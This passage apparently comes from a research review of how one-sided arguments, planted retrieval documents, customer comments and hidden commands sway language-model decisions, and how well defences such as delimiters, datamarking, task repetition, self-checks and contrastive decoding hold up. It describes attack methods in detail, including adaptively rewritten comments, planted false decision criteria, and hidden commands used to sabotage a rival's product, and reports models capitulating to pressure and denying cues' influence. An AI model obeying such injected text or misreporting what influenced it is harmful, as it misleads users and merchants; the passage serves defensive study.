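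These are the most striking cases, and a lone argument typically has a smaller effect. The paper is also inconsistent about whether "pro" or "con" arguments have the stronger effect. According to the results section, all models but one responded more strongly to a lone "con" argument than to a lone "pro" one, but according to the conclusion, only the Grok and GPT models did, while the Llama and Claude models responded more strongly to a lone "pro" argument.

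Giving a model equal numbers of arguments for each side can change whether it takes a position, so balancing a one-sided prompt doesn't simply restore the model's original behaviour. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position in 83.3% of its answers on gun control. Its refusal rate was above 30% on 19 of the 107 issues. The refusals disappeared when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

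Triedman and Shmatikov's summary score measures how readily a model abandons its original position. It cannot show how well balance works as a defence, because it combines all the conditions that contain arguments and gives the most weight to changes that occur when each side has the same number of arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov do not judge whether a high score is good, since the issues are matters of opinion.

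### How the answer format changes the effect

The same arguments can have a large effect or none, depending on the form of the answer. In a single-author preprint, *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested five models on 30 historical, political and religious topics. Each topic had three to seven one-sentence arguments, all for the same side. The model received them either as a list or in a dialogue where it had supposedly already agreed with each one. The question asked for a "yes"/"no" answer or an "I agree"/"I disagree" answer, and was either direct ("Is this bad?") or a request to confirm a stated view ("This is bad. Right?").

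The table gives the number of topics, out of 30, on which the model started out neutral or opposed and ended up on the side the arguments supported. The first number in each cell is for the dialogue and the second is for the list.

| Question | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, yes or no | 2 / 14 | 11 / 11 | 8 / 8 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 6 |
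| Direct, agree or disagree | 16 / 11 | 12 / 13 | 8 / 4 | 5 / 16 | 12 / 3 |
| Confirm, yes or no | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Confirm, agree or disagree | 8 / 3 | 11 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 14 / 19 | 14 / 3 |

Cisneros-Velarde suggests that "I agree" puts the model in a personal role, so its supposed earlier agreement matters more. "Yes", on this account, invites an impersonal judgment, for which a plain list works better. This explanation fits gpt-oss-120b well, but Mistral 7B shows the opposite pattern on agree-or-disagree questions.

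When asked to confirm a view with "yes" or "no", the models almost always gave a neutral reply, with or without arguments, so the zeros don't show that they resisted the arguments. A typed decision model can't give a neutral reply, so a shop that uses one can't count on the same protection. More generally, a defence that works for a chat model in one answer format may not work in another.

Replacing the arguments with ones from another topic made the models agree less often, so the content of the arguments mattered, not just the extra text. The study included no counterarguments, so it cannot show whether they would have cancelled the effect.

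### A quota for each side

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, directly tested a balanced context as a defence. Their October preprint, like *The Illusion of Choice*, is about retrieval-augmented generation. In their scenario, someone adds documents to the collection that are factually correct but all argue for one side, so a fact-checker has nothing to remove.

The defence selects from the search results before they reach the model. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as for, against or neutral. The system passes on the two highest-ranked documents for, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral one. If any group has too few documents, the system searches down to rank 50. If there are still too few, it fills the remaining places by search rank, so the final five may be unbalanced. The full version also adds to the prompt a warning that the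 material may be slanted and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally.

The researchers used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. A separate model scored each answer +1 if it supported the position in the question, −1 if it opposed that position, and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's average scores when planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a topic.

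| What the model received | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing the documents reduced slant much more than the instruction alone, and combining the two left almost no average slant. The combined defence also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. When the planted documents were in favour, it reduced these models' scores from a range of +0.318 to +0.495 to a range of +0.045 to +0.063. When the planted documents were against, the benefit for Gemma was uncertain because the attack had hardly changed its score.

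With balanced documents alone, the score was +0.153, even though the model had received equal numbers of documents from each side. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval runs from +0.057 to +0.249. Labelling errors aren't the main reason either, since the score was still +0.137 on questions where the classifier had labelled all five documents correctly.

A quota controls how many documents each side gets, but not how persuasive they are. After balancing, the model still received an average of 1.18 planted documents per question, down from 1.74. Most of these probably took places reserved for documents in favour. An attacker can therefore fill more than half of one side's places with documents written for the purpose, while the other side's places are filled from whatever the collection already contained.

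### Why equal numbers need not cancel

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a balanced context can leave a slant. Suppose each piece of context adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the option it favours. The log-odds of A are then

L = b + a − c

where b is the starting value, a is the strength of the argument for A, and c is the strength of the argument for B. A model that starts at 50% has b = 0. An argument for A worth 1.5 raises the probability of A to 82%. Adding an argument for B worth 0.5 gives L = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which leaves A at 73%. The context contains one argument for each side, but most of the shift remains.

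Opposing arguments can differ in how strongly they affect a model because one argument is better or because the model is easier to push in one direction. Blandfort and colleagues found the second problem in many models that looked impartial. If a customer spends an hour on his plea and the shop adds one stock sentence about its deadline, we can't tell from the number of arguments how far the plea still moves the decision.

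Even arguments of equal strength only return the model to b, which may not be neutral. In MillStone, all five models tested on the full set leaned towards the "pro" side on 58% to 79% of issues when given no arguments. Yang and colleagues' results are weak evidence of a similar lean. They tested balanced documents without the instruction, with planted documents arguing for or against at four concentrations each. All eight average scores were slightly positive, including those where the planted documents argued against, but only one was clearly different from zero.

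### Do the effects of cues add?

Language models don't always follow the additive model. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that allow a rough check. In one task, models judged whether sentences from meetings of the US central bank favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers gave the models up to three cues that pointed to the wrong answer. One was a claim that 70% of the answers in the set were the wrong option, another was a claim that most people chose that option, and the third was a threat of severe punishment for picking the right option if it turned out to be wrong.

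If the cues' effects add in log-odds, the accuracy without cues can be calculated from the other results. Its log-odds, b, are half the difference between the sum of the log-odds for the three single-cue accuracies and the log-odds for the accuracy with all three cues together. The last two columns show this implied accuracy and the accuracy Lyu and colleagues achieved by finding and rewriting the misleading sentences.

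| Model | Answer shares | Majority view | Punishment | All three | Implied without cues | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 87% | 52% | 19% | 94% | 93–96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.2% | 85.6% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 91% | 86–91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.2% | 46.8% | 79.8% | 1.6% | 96% | 84–86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 54.6% | 79.0% | 54.8% | 70% | 83–85% |

Adding the cues' separate effects predicts their combined effect reasonably well for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the implied accuracy looks too high, which suggests that the three cues together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered it by less than the sum, and all three together were no worse than the majority view alone. The check is crude because accuracy after rewriting is only a stand-in for accuracy without cues, and averages over many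 questions can hide what happens in a single decision.

All of those cues pushed the same way, while a balanced context depends on opposing arguments cancelling. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about removing statues give a rough test of whether arguments combine as if each had a fixed strength. With arguments against removal only, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time (log-odds of 3.55). With three arguments against and one in favour, this fell to 59.4% (log-odds of 0.38). If the first set also had three arguments, each added about 1.18 to the log-odds of opposing removal, and the one in favour subtracted 3.17. Three arguments in favour and one against should then give log-odds of about 8.3 for removal, or almost 100%, but the observed figure was 93.3%. If the first set had five arguments, the prediction is 98.9%, which is still too high, so fixed strengths don't fit this case well. However, Triedman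 and Shmatikov picked this case as an illustration, and the results pool different wordings and randomly chosen arguments.

In Cisneros-Velarde's results, topics with more arguments did not consistently produce more changes of opinion. But each topic had different arguments, so these results can't isolate the effect of their number. A better test would add arguments one at a time to both sides of the same question and measure the log-odds after each addition.

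One possible but unproven explanation for the health insurance result is that disagreement is itself a signal. A model that sees only arguments against a law might treat the matter as settled, and one opposing argument might return it to its original view. If so, a short note for the other side could have a larger effect than the additive model predicts.

### The order of the two sides

A balanced context has to put one side first. Triedman and Shmatikov shuffled the arguments, so any effect of order should largely cancel out in their averages. It would not cancel out for a shop that always places the customer's comment after its own note.

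Evidence is mixed on which position has the advantage. Triedman and Shmatikov cite a study in which larger models favoured later evidence. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that model-written summaries emphasised the earlier parts of a text in 10.12% of cases. An earlier version of their paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), cites work in which models answered more accurately when the relevant document came near the beginning or the end.

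Running the case in both orders is simpler than guessing the effect of order. If the last position adds a fixed amount k to whichever side occupies it, the log-odds of A are b + a − c + k in one order and b + a − c − k in the other. Averaging them removes k but not any difference between a and c. A decision that changes with the order is also a good candidate for human review.

### Who writes the missing side?

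Yang and colleagues' system selects existing documents, so it doesn't invent arguments, but it fails if the collection has nothing for one side. People wrote the arguments used in MillStone and rewrote the prompts in CFA Institute's study. A shop with thousands of refund requests would probably have a model write the missing side, and that text could have its own slant. Alessa and colleagues found that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases.

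A model can also remove the slant from a prompt instead of adding the other side. Lyu and colleagues tested an earlier method, called self-help, in which the model rewrites its own prompt. On the central bank task, self-help raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 61.5% to 92.5% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 83.5% to 81.2%. Their own method finds the sentences that contain a bias, identifies the kind of bias, and rewrites the prompt, repeating the process if necessary. It reached 95.0% with GPT-4o and 89.2% with Llama.

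These results measure accuracy, which is what a shop cares about. But every cue that Lyu and colleagues added was false or irrelevant, so removing it could only help. The results don't show whether the same method would keep relevant information, such as a customer's report that his kettle leaked.

Asking a model to write the missing side is also risky when a case really has only one side. If the shop asks for the best argument for refusing a refund to someone whose kettle leaked on arrival, the model may give a bad argument or invent a fact, as the model that wrote the additions in *JevOut* did when allowed to. A model that writes balancing notes would have to be told not to add new facts, and someone would have to check the notes for them.

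### False balance

Adding the other side can make a sound decision worse even if nobody has tried to manipulate the model. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose the repair desk has confirmed the leak and the model approves the refund with a probability of 88%, or 1.99 in log-odds. As a precaution, the shop adds a counterargument to every request, which in this case is that the customer asked after the 30-day limit. If this lowers the log-odds by 1.5, to 0.49, the probability of approval falls to 62%.

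At 62% the model still approves the refund, so the customer loses nothing if the shop uses only the decision. If the model had started at 75%, the same note would have lowered the probability to 40% and turned a correct approval into a refusal. False balance is therefore most dangerous when the model only slightly favours the right answer. The shop also can't easily limit the note to manipulative comments, because it would first have to identify them.

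Yang and colleagues tested their full defence on a collection without planted documents. The average stance hardly changed. A model rating the answers on a five-point scale gave them 4.51 for their coverage of the arguments, compared with 4.00 without the defence. Its ratings for accuracy and support from the sources stayed about the same. These results are encouraging for a system that explains controversies, but the test could not detect false balance because none of the questions had a single accepted answer for the extra arguments to displace.

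An average score near zero can also result from answers slanted in opposite directions that cancel out, as the opposite flips did in the direction-flipped audit. In the shop, a rule that wrongly approves ten refunds and wrongly refuses ten others would score as perfectly balanced on this measure.

Asking users whether an answer seems fair doesn't solve this. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and his coauthors prompted models to take a neutral stance, and users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. That is useful for questions on which people disagree, such as the death penalty, but when a kettle leaked on arrival, an answer that gives equal weight to approval and refusal is wrong even if it sounds fair.

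## Do warnings and reminders in the prompt help?

A shop that doesn't want to write a counterargument for every refund request can leave the customer's comment in place and add a warning about it, which helps somewhat. On Jev, four kinds of warning each stopped between 41% and 57% of the comments that had previously flipped a decision. But when the attacker wrote new comments with the warning already in place, the number of successful attacks fell by only 24% to 38%. The best warning for one model was sometimes the worst for another.

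### What each method changes in the input

Wang and colleagues tested the first four of these methods, and the fifth comes from research on software agents.

- Instruction to discount comments. A sentence placed with the question states that the comments are unverified opinions from third parties, that they are not part of the record, and that they must not change the answer.
- Delimiters. The software puts a pair of symbols around the comments, and the prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them.
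- Datamarking. The software replaces every space in the comments with a marker, so that part of the customer's argument would read "thirty^working^days". The prompt explains that marked text is untrusted and must not change the facts, the question or the answer.
- Repeating the task. After the comments, the software restates the question and tells the model to answer it from the original record only. Security researchers call this the sandwich defence, because the untrusted text sits between two statements of the task.
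- Self-checking. The prompt tells the model to make sure, before it replies, that its answer doesn't adopt a preference or an instruction that someone has planted.

Only datamarking alters the customer's text. The other methods add something around it and rely on that to change how the model interprets the text. All five can be used with a hosted model whose internals the shop can't change, and the first four need no extra query.

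Delimiters and datamarking come from spotlighting, a defence against commands hidden in documents. A customer who argues that thirty days must mean thirty working days isn't giving a command, so telling the model not to obey him may not have any effect.

### Results on Jev

Wang and colleagues first resubmitted the 75 sets of comments from earlier attacks that had flipped correct decisions, this time with each defence in place. Then they reran the whole attack against each defence on about 60 decisions, so that the attacker could write new comments and see how well they worked. Finally, they measured Jev's accuracy on all 300 test questions without any comments.

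| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Successes in the rerun, without and with the defence | Fall in successes | Correct answers without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 219 of 300 |
| Instruction | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 → 14 of 59 | 30% | 220 of 300 |
| Delimiters | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 → 14 of 59 | 30% | 214 of 300 |
| Datamarking | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 → 16 of 60 | 24% | 215 of 300 |
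| Repeating the task | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 → 13 of 59 | 38% | 219 of 300 |

The last column suggests that the extra wording does little harm to ordinary decisions. The largest difference is five questions out of 300, and some of that is probably noise, since repeating an identical query also changes a few of Jev's answers. But these inputs had no comments, so the test can't show how the wording affects decisions that come with a useful comment. An instruction that comments must not change the answer applies to relevant information, such as a report that a kettle leaks, as well as to pleas.

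The replay results overstate how much warnings and reminders help. The attack stops as soon as a decision flips by the required margin, and then drops any comment it doesn't need. The replayed comments are therefore often only just strong enough to flip the decision, and a small loss of influence can make them fail.

Suppose that Jev would wrongly approve a refund with a probability of 20% without comments and 62% with them. In log-odds, the comments have moved the decision from −1.39 to 0.49, a shift of 1.88. If a warning takes away 0.6 of that shift, the log-odds fall to −0.11 and the probability to 47%. The shop now refuses, and the replay counts the attack as blocked, even though the comments still have about two thirds of their original effect. A slightly stronger comment would flip the decision again. (These numbers are invented, and Wang and colleagues don't report how far each warning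 moved the probabilities.)

In the rerun, the attacker could look for that stronger comment. With the instruction, 14 of 59 decisions still flipped, about one in four, compared with one in three without it. Wang and colleagues compared each defence with three undefended runs and found that every reduction was statistically significant, so the warnings have a real effect.

The order of the four defences in the rerun is much less certain. Repeating the task blocked the fewest replayed attacks but did best in the rerun, where 13 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 14 to 16 against the others. That gap of one to three could easily be chance, because each defence faced only one rerun, and three runs of the attack on an undefended Jev also differed by up to three successes (21, 24 and 22).

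A more capable attacker might also flip more decisions than these figures suggest. A fairly small open model, Gemma4-12B, wrote the comments in all the reruns. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model, gpt-6-luna, the share of decisions flipped without new facts rose from 34% to 58% for Jev with no defences. They did not repeat this test with the warnings.

### Why rewriting the comments works

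The model still reads the comment, so its answer depends on how the comment is worded. An attacker who can try several wordings and see the results will keep the ones that work despite the warning.

Suppose a warning blocks 55% of the comments that would otherwise flip a decision, and an attacker has three such comments. If the warning affected each comment independently, it would block all three only 17% of the time (0.55³). The effects aren't independent, because a model that discounts one argument will probably discount a similar one. Still, a defence that blocks more than half of these comments can leave most decisions exposed to an attacker who has several to choose from.

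Wang and colleagues also tested a filter. They explicitly asked Jev whether any comment changed or reinterpreted the rule for the decision, and discarded the comments if the answer was yes. The filter targets the most effective type of argument in their attack, and it flagged 46 of 51 replayed comments of that type. Overall, it blocked 49 of the 75 replayed attacks (65%).

When Wang and colleagues reran the attack against the filter, successes fell from 21 to 8 out of 60, a much larger drop than any of the warnings produced. But in six of those eight successes, the attack had switched to types of argument the filter didn't target, such as a new reading of the evidence. The researchers didn't measure how many helpful comments the filter would throw away.

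A rule that sends uncertain answers to a person has the same weakness, because the comments affect the model's confidence as well as its answer. The rule blocked 64% of replayed attacks but reduced successes by only 38% in the rerun. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on adversarial attacks in machine learning, which also found that defences worked less well once attackers adapted to them. Their preferred defence, the Provenance Gate, avoids the problem by excluding the outside comments from the decision.

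Which of the two tests matters more to a shop depends on who writes to it. The attack could query Jev up to 100 times for each decision, while an ordinary customer sends one message. A customer who copies a message that worked at another shop has chances closer to those in the replay. But customers can share what worked, and someone who makes many claims can experiment across them, so the replay figures may not hold for long.

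### The best warning depends on the model

Wang and colleagues repeated the replay test on five other typed decision models, using the comments that had succeeded against each one. Three are versions of kev, with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Strands has about 2 billion parameters, and laya uses a type of network that can read only short inputs. The table shows how many attacks each defence blocked.

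| Model | Attacks replayed | Instruction | Delimiters | Datamarking | Repeating the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75 | 41 (55%) | 43 (57%) | 37 (49%) | 31 (41%) |
| laya | 29 | 3 (10%) | 2 (7%) | 14 (48%) | 6 (21%) |
| kev-0.8B | 52 | 3 (6%) | 6 (12%) | 27 (52%) | 13 (25%) |
| strands | 57 | 2 (4%) | 5 (9%) | 20 (35%) | 13 (23%) |
| kev-4B | 44 | 15 (34%) | 7 (16%) | 8 (18%) | 15 (34%) |
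| kev-9B | 43 | 17 (40%) | 20 (47%) | 8 (19%) | 18 (42%) |

The instruction blocked 41 of 75 attacks on Jev but only 2 of 57 on strands, so a developer who chose this warning based on Jev's results would have almost no protection on strands. Delimiters worked best on Jev and kev-9B and worst on laya. Datamarking worked best on laya, kev-0.8B and strands, and worst on kev-9B.

The instruction may work better on larger models. It had almost no effect on laya, kev-0.8B and strands, but a much stronger one on the two larger versions of kev. To follow it, a model must connect a sentence in the question with a label further down and then act on it, which small models may do badly. Datamarking may work on small models simply because text without spaces is harder to read. If so, it would weaken a valid correction as much as a misleading argument. Nobody has tested this explanation, and with only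 six models the pattern could be a coincidence.

These are also replay results, with the bias described above. Wang and colleagues reran the attack against the warnings only on Jev, so the warnings could protect the other five models even less against new comments.

### Warnings about commands don't cover false criteria

The wording of a warning determines what it covers, and many warnings mention only commands. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) compared attacks that order a model to give a certain answer with attacks that plant a false criterion for the decision. For example, a line in an email might state that only messages with active links now count as spam. The model then continues its task but applies the false criterion.

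The models had to identify toxic comments, negative film reviews and spam. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000 texts per task and counted the share of initially correct answers that flipped. In their main warning, they told the model that malicious users might try to change its instructions and asked it to focus on the text it had to classify. The table shows results for one of the command attacks and for the false criteria, with and without this warning.

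| Model and task | Command, no warning | Command, with warning | False criteria, no warning | False criteria, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, toxic comments | 55.2% | 7.5% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 13.8% | 1.8% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, spam | 100% | 64.2% | 92.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, toxic comments | 100% | 25.6% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, reviews | 100% | 1.6% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
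| Gemma-3-27B, spam | 100% | 67.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The warning greatly reduced the success of the commands on four of the six rows but had almost no effect on the false criteria. On reviews, it cut the commands' success rate on Gemma from 100% to 1.6%, so someone who tested it only against commands would conclude that it worked well there. Results against commands also varied with the attack. A longer attack that gradually leads up to its command succeeded every time on Qwen3-4B, whatever the defence.

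Liu and colleagues also tested a shorter reminder not to follow commands in the text, and repeating the task after the text. Neither helped much against the false criteria. Repeating the task had no effect on Gemma against the command in the table, which still succeeded every time on all three tasks. It also raised the success rate of another command attack on Gemma, from 38.8% to 66.1% on toxic comments and from 51.4% to 75.7% on reviews.

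Two differences may explain why warnings failed completely here but blocked about half of the replayed attacks on Jev. The instruction on Jev ruled out any influence from the comments, not just commands. Also, the planted criteria here were presented as the official rules for the task, a tactic Wang and colleagues did not allow their attacker to use.

It probably also matters whether the untrusted text is separate from the evidence the model needs. In a refund case, the order record and the customer's comment are separate, so the shop can tell the model to answer from the record alone. A spam filter has to judge the suspicious email itself, so it can't be told to ignore the email, only to treat it as evidence and not as a source of rules. Stating the correct rules in the prompt, as a criterion anchor does, would at least let the model compare them with any false rules in the email.

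### Asking the model to check itself

Self-checking doesn't require the shop to know in advance which text is suspect, but a model can correct only the outside influences it notices. In the direction-flipped audit, models usually denied that a cue had affected them even when it had.

The most direct test is in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026), an ICML paper by a different Wang from the lead author of the Jev study. It concerns agents that use software tools and keep some state between steps, such as a list of tool names and what each one does. Wang planted a false fact, a preference, an instruction or a persona in that state. A planted preference might be to always recommend the programming language Python. A separate model then judged whether the agent's later answers had adopted the planted content, which Wang calls contamination.

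Telling GPT-4o-mini to check its own answer made no difference. Its contamination rate was 75% with and without the check. Results on three other models varied widely:

| Model | Runs per condition | No defence | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

Contamination on Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 14 of 20 runs (70%) to 16 (80%) with self-checks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wang gives this increase the most attention, and suggests that checking gives the model another opportunity to reaffirm the planted content. The improvement on Gemini, from 20 contaminated runs to 11, is much harder to explain by chance. From this evidence, self-checks appear unreliable, but it doesn't establish that they make any model worse.

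An explicit order of priority did better on GPT-4o-mini. Ranking the system prompt above the user's messages, and those above anything returned by a tool, reduced contamination from 75% to 25%. A filter that removed suspicious patterns from the output also reduced it to 25%.

The 100 runs for each defence are 25 repetitions of four scenarios with the model's randomness turned off, so they provide less evidence than 100 different scenarios would. Of the seven rates that Wang reports for GPT-4o-mini, six are exactly 25%, 50% or 75%, as you would expect if each scenario nearly always came out the same way. If so, the priority order fixed two of the four scenarios. Wang tested the priority order only on GPT-4o-mini.

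A priority order settles conflicts between instructions, for example when a tool's output contains an instruction to ignore the system prompt. It is unclear how much this would help with refunds. A customer who reads "thirty days" in the shop's refund policy as working days claims to be applying the policy, so the model could put the policy first and still accept his reading.

Self-checks worked better when the model ran them in a separate, clean context. In another experiment, Wang had eight models answer and then verify the answer in a new call that didn't contain the planted material. Contamination fell for all eight, by between 20% and 79%. In total, 86 of 160 runs were contaminated without the check and 50 of 160 with it. GPT-4o-mini, which had gained nothing from checking itself in the original context, went from 10 contaminated runs out of 20 to 5.

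Wang's explanation is that a model in a contaminated context has nothing sound to compare its answer with. This also fits how Llama 3.1 8B handled different kinds of planted content. It always rejected the claim that the capital of France is Lyon, presumably because it knew the right answer, but it still followed a planted preference in all ten runs after ten further turns. But two other models kept accepting the planted facts, so knowing the answer isn't always enough. In the shop, a model can check its count of the days against the order record, but if a comment has changed how it understands "days", it will use the same mistaken definition when it checks.

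### Telling the model to hold its position

Warnings usually concern a source, such as a customer or a tool, but an instruction can also describe a type of argument that shouldn't change the answer. Au and Noronha (2026) tested this in *Beyond Social Pressure* with philosophical challenges that attack the basis for holding any position. In the refund case, the equivalent would be a customer arguing that "delivery" is only a social convention, so nobody can say his request was late.

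The benchmark has 90 questions, each in a plain version and a version with a philosophical challenge. GPT-4o compared a model's two answers to each question and classified the position in the second as maintained, partly conceded or fully conceded. Among seven models, the share of answers in which the position was at least partly conceded ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B.

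Au and Noronha tried four methods that don't need access to a model's internals. They ran all 90 questions on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen and 24 of those questions on Ministral 8B.

- An epistemic anchor tells the model to keep to positions supported by evidence, and to distinguish a philosophical disagreement from a change in the facts or logic.
- A persona-stability prompt tells the model that it has a stable identity and that arguments about the self don't alter its commitments.
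- A reasoning scaffold asks the model to state its position and assess whether the challenge changes the basis for it before answering.
- Self-consistency generates three answers and picks the one that hedges least and, where possible, stays closest to the answer to the plain question.

The anchor reduced capitulation more than any other single method on both models. The persona prompt helped mainly when the challenge denied that the model had a lasting self, and combining it with the anchor worked best. Self-consistency had little effect. If most of a model's answers capitulate, choosing among three of them often won't recover the original position.

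The scaffold gave mixed results and sometimes backfired. The model went through both sides of the philosophical dispute without settling on a position, and moved towards the challenge. This is a problem for any self-check that asks for more reasoning, because the extra reasoning can increase the argument's influence on the model.

Au and Noronha describe these effects without giving percentages, so the size of the anchor's benefit is unknown. Both models are small. The scoring is also a weak measure of decisions, because an answer that keeps its position but adds a qualification can count as partly giving way. Ministral 8B gave way fully in only 12.2% of its answers, but fully or partly in 86.7%. A prompt that merely made a model sound more confident would therefore improve its score. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on whether an answer had given way, with a kappa of 0.395 on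 30 items.

The same benchmark includes two methods for developers who can change how a model computes its answer. Activation steering adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal state, based on the difference between earlier runs in which it held its position and runs in which it gave way. Contrastive decoding runs the plain and the challenged question side by side and moves the answer away from the effect of the challenge. If ℓ_plain and ℓ_pressure are the model's scores for a possible next word in the two versions, the new score is

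ℓ = ℓ_plain + α(ℓ_plain − ℓ_pressure)

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. Contrastive decoding worked on both open models that Au and Noronha tested. Together with steering, it brought capitulation close to zero on Mistral 7B, but the evaluation used only 24 questions, six for each type of challenge.

With α at zero, the formula cancels the pressure and gives the model's answer to the plain question. Any higher value pushes the answer further in the direction opposite to the pressure. Suppose a model would approve a refund with a probability of 27% without the customer's comment (log-odds of −1.0) and 62% with it (0.5). With α at 0.5, the log-odds become −1.0 + 0.5 × (−1.0 − 0.5) = −1.75, and the probability of approval drops to 15%. The comment has made a refusal more likely than if the customer had written nothing, even if he truthfully reported that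 the kettle leaked. Au and Noronha warn that their method could make a model resist legitimate changes of mind. They saw no systematic sign of this, but with six questions per type they couldn't rule it out.

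## When does a defence push the decision too far the other way?

A defence over-corrects when it leaves the decision biased against the side that the pressure favoured. Contrastive decoding can do this at high settings, and so can a simple instruction in the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. Each prompt contained both parties' full accounts, and only the labels showing which account was the user's changed. GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with a position were on average 9.34 higher when it was the user's than when it was the other party's. With an instruction not to favour the user, they were 5.94 lower when the position was the user's. The same instruction hardly helped on a small Qwen model, which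 still favoured the user by more than 11 in log-odds.

### One altered document out of 40

The most detailed example is *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), which studied product recommendations. Paeng gave a model 40 Korean-language reviews and product pages about wireless earbuds and asked for its top two recommendations. Four of the documents covered the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with competitive specifications. Paeng altered one of the four, a blog review, and counted how often the Edifier reached the top two.

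One version of the review added hidden commands to recommend the Edifier and was about 10% longer than the original. Another had no commands but added an enthusiastic story, signs that the review was up to date, and an unfounded claim that the product was number one. A third combined the commands and the persuasion with a sensational opening, and was about three times as long as the original.

| Model | Trials per version | Original review | Persuasion only | Commands only | Everything |
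|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The commands worked on GPT-4o-mini but backfired on Sonnet and Opus. On Opus, the commands alone cut the Edifier's share from 54% to 8%. Persuasion alone raised the share to 66%, but a review with both persuasion and commands cut it to 0%. When the commands came in a longer review, the product's share rose from 24–44% to 82–100% on three newer GPT models.

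*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the effect depends on the model and the type of text. GPT-4o-mini was fairly resistant to candidates' self-praise but more vulnerable to planted instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to both.

If Opus handled the commands well by ignoring them and using the rest of the review, the Edifier's share should stay near 54%. Opus might also reasonably discard the whole review. To estimate the effect of that, Paeng replaced the review with one of a Sennheiser product, which never reached the top two itself. Opus then recommended the Edifier in 28% of trials. The review containing the commands lowered the Edifier's share more than removing its review did, even though the other three Edifier documents were unchanged. This suggests that Opus penalised the product as well as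 the document.

The evidence for this wider penalty is weaker on Sonnet. Removing the review lowered the Edifier's share to 8%, the same as with the commands, so Sonnet may simply have discarded the document. On Opus, among other brands, the combined changes lowered the share for Apple's AirPods from 76% to 42%, while the drop for Samsung's Galaxy Buds, from 34% to 20%, could be chance. Neither brand showed a clear change on Sonnet.

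The penalty seems limited to the brand the commands promote. When Paeng put commands in an Apple document instead, the Edifier's share did not change significantly on any of the three Claude models.

Paeng proposes that safety training teaches the model to treat the commands as a violation, so it trusts the whole brand less. But Haiku has similar training and showed no such drop, and the GPT models have safety training too. Paeng also accepts that a simple reaction to keywords would produce the same results.

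### Who pays for the penalty

A rival of Edifier could publish a review containing hidden commands to recommend the Edifier. If a shopping assistant found it, Edifier would lose recommendations without having done anything wrong, and the shopper would miss a product that Opus otherwise picked about half the time. Neither would see any sign of the problem, because Opus never refused to answer and instead returned an ordinary ranking of other products.

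*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) compares a seller's marketing cue to a hidden discount, because it makes a shopping agent more likely to choose the product, as a lower price would. On Opus, planted commands act more like a hidden surcharge. They make the agent less likely to choose the product, so a seller can use them against a rival's product.

The attack wouldn't help every rival. In the 50 Opus trials with the combined changes, AirPods filled 43 of the 100 places, Galaxy Buds 28 and Sony's earbuds 16, so the benefit went mostly to well-known brands. The rival would also need to know which model shoppers use, since the same commands more than doubled the Edifier's share on GPT-4o-mini. Paeng presents the attack only as a technical possibility, because the experiment skipped the search stage and gave every document straight to the model.

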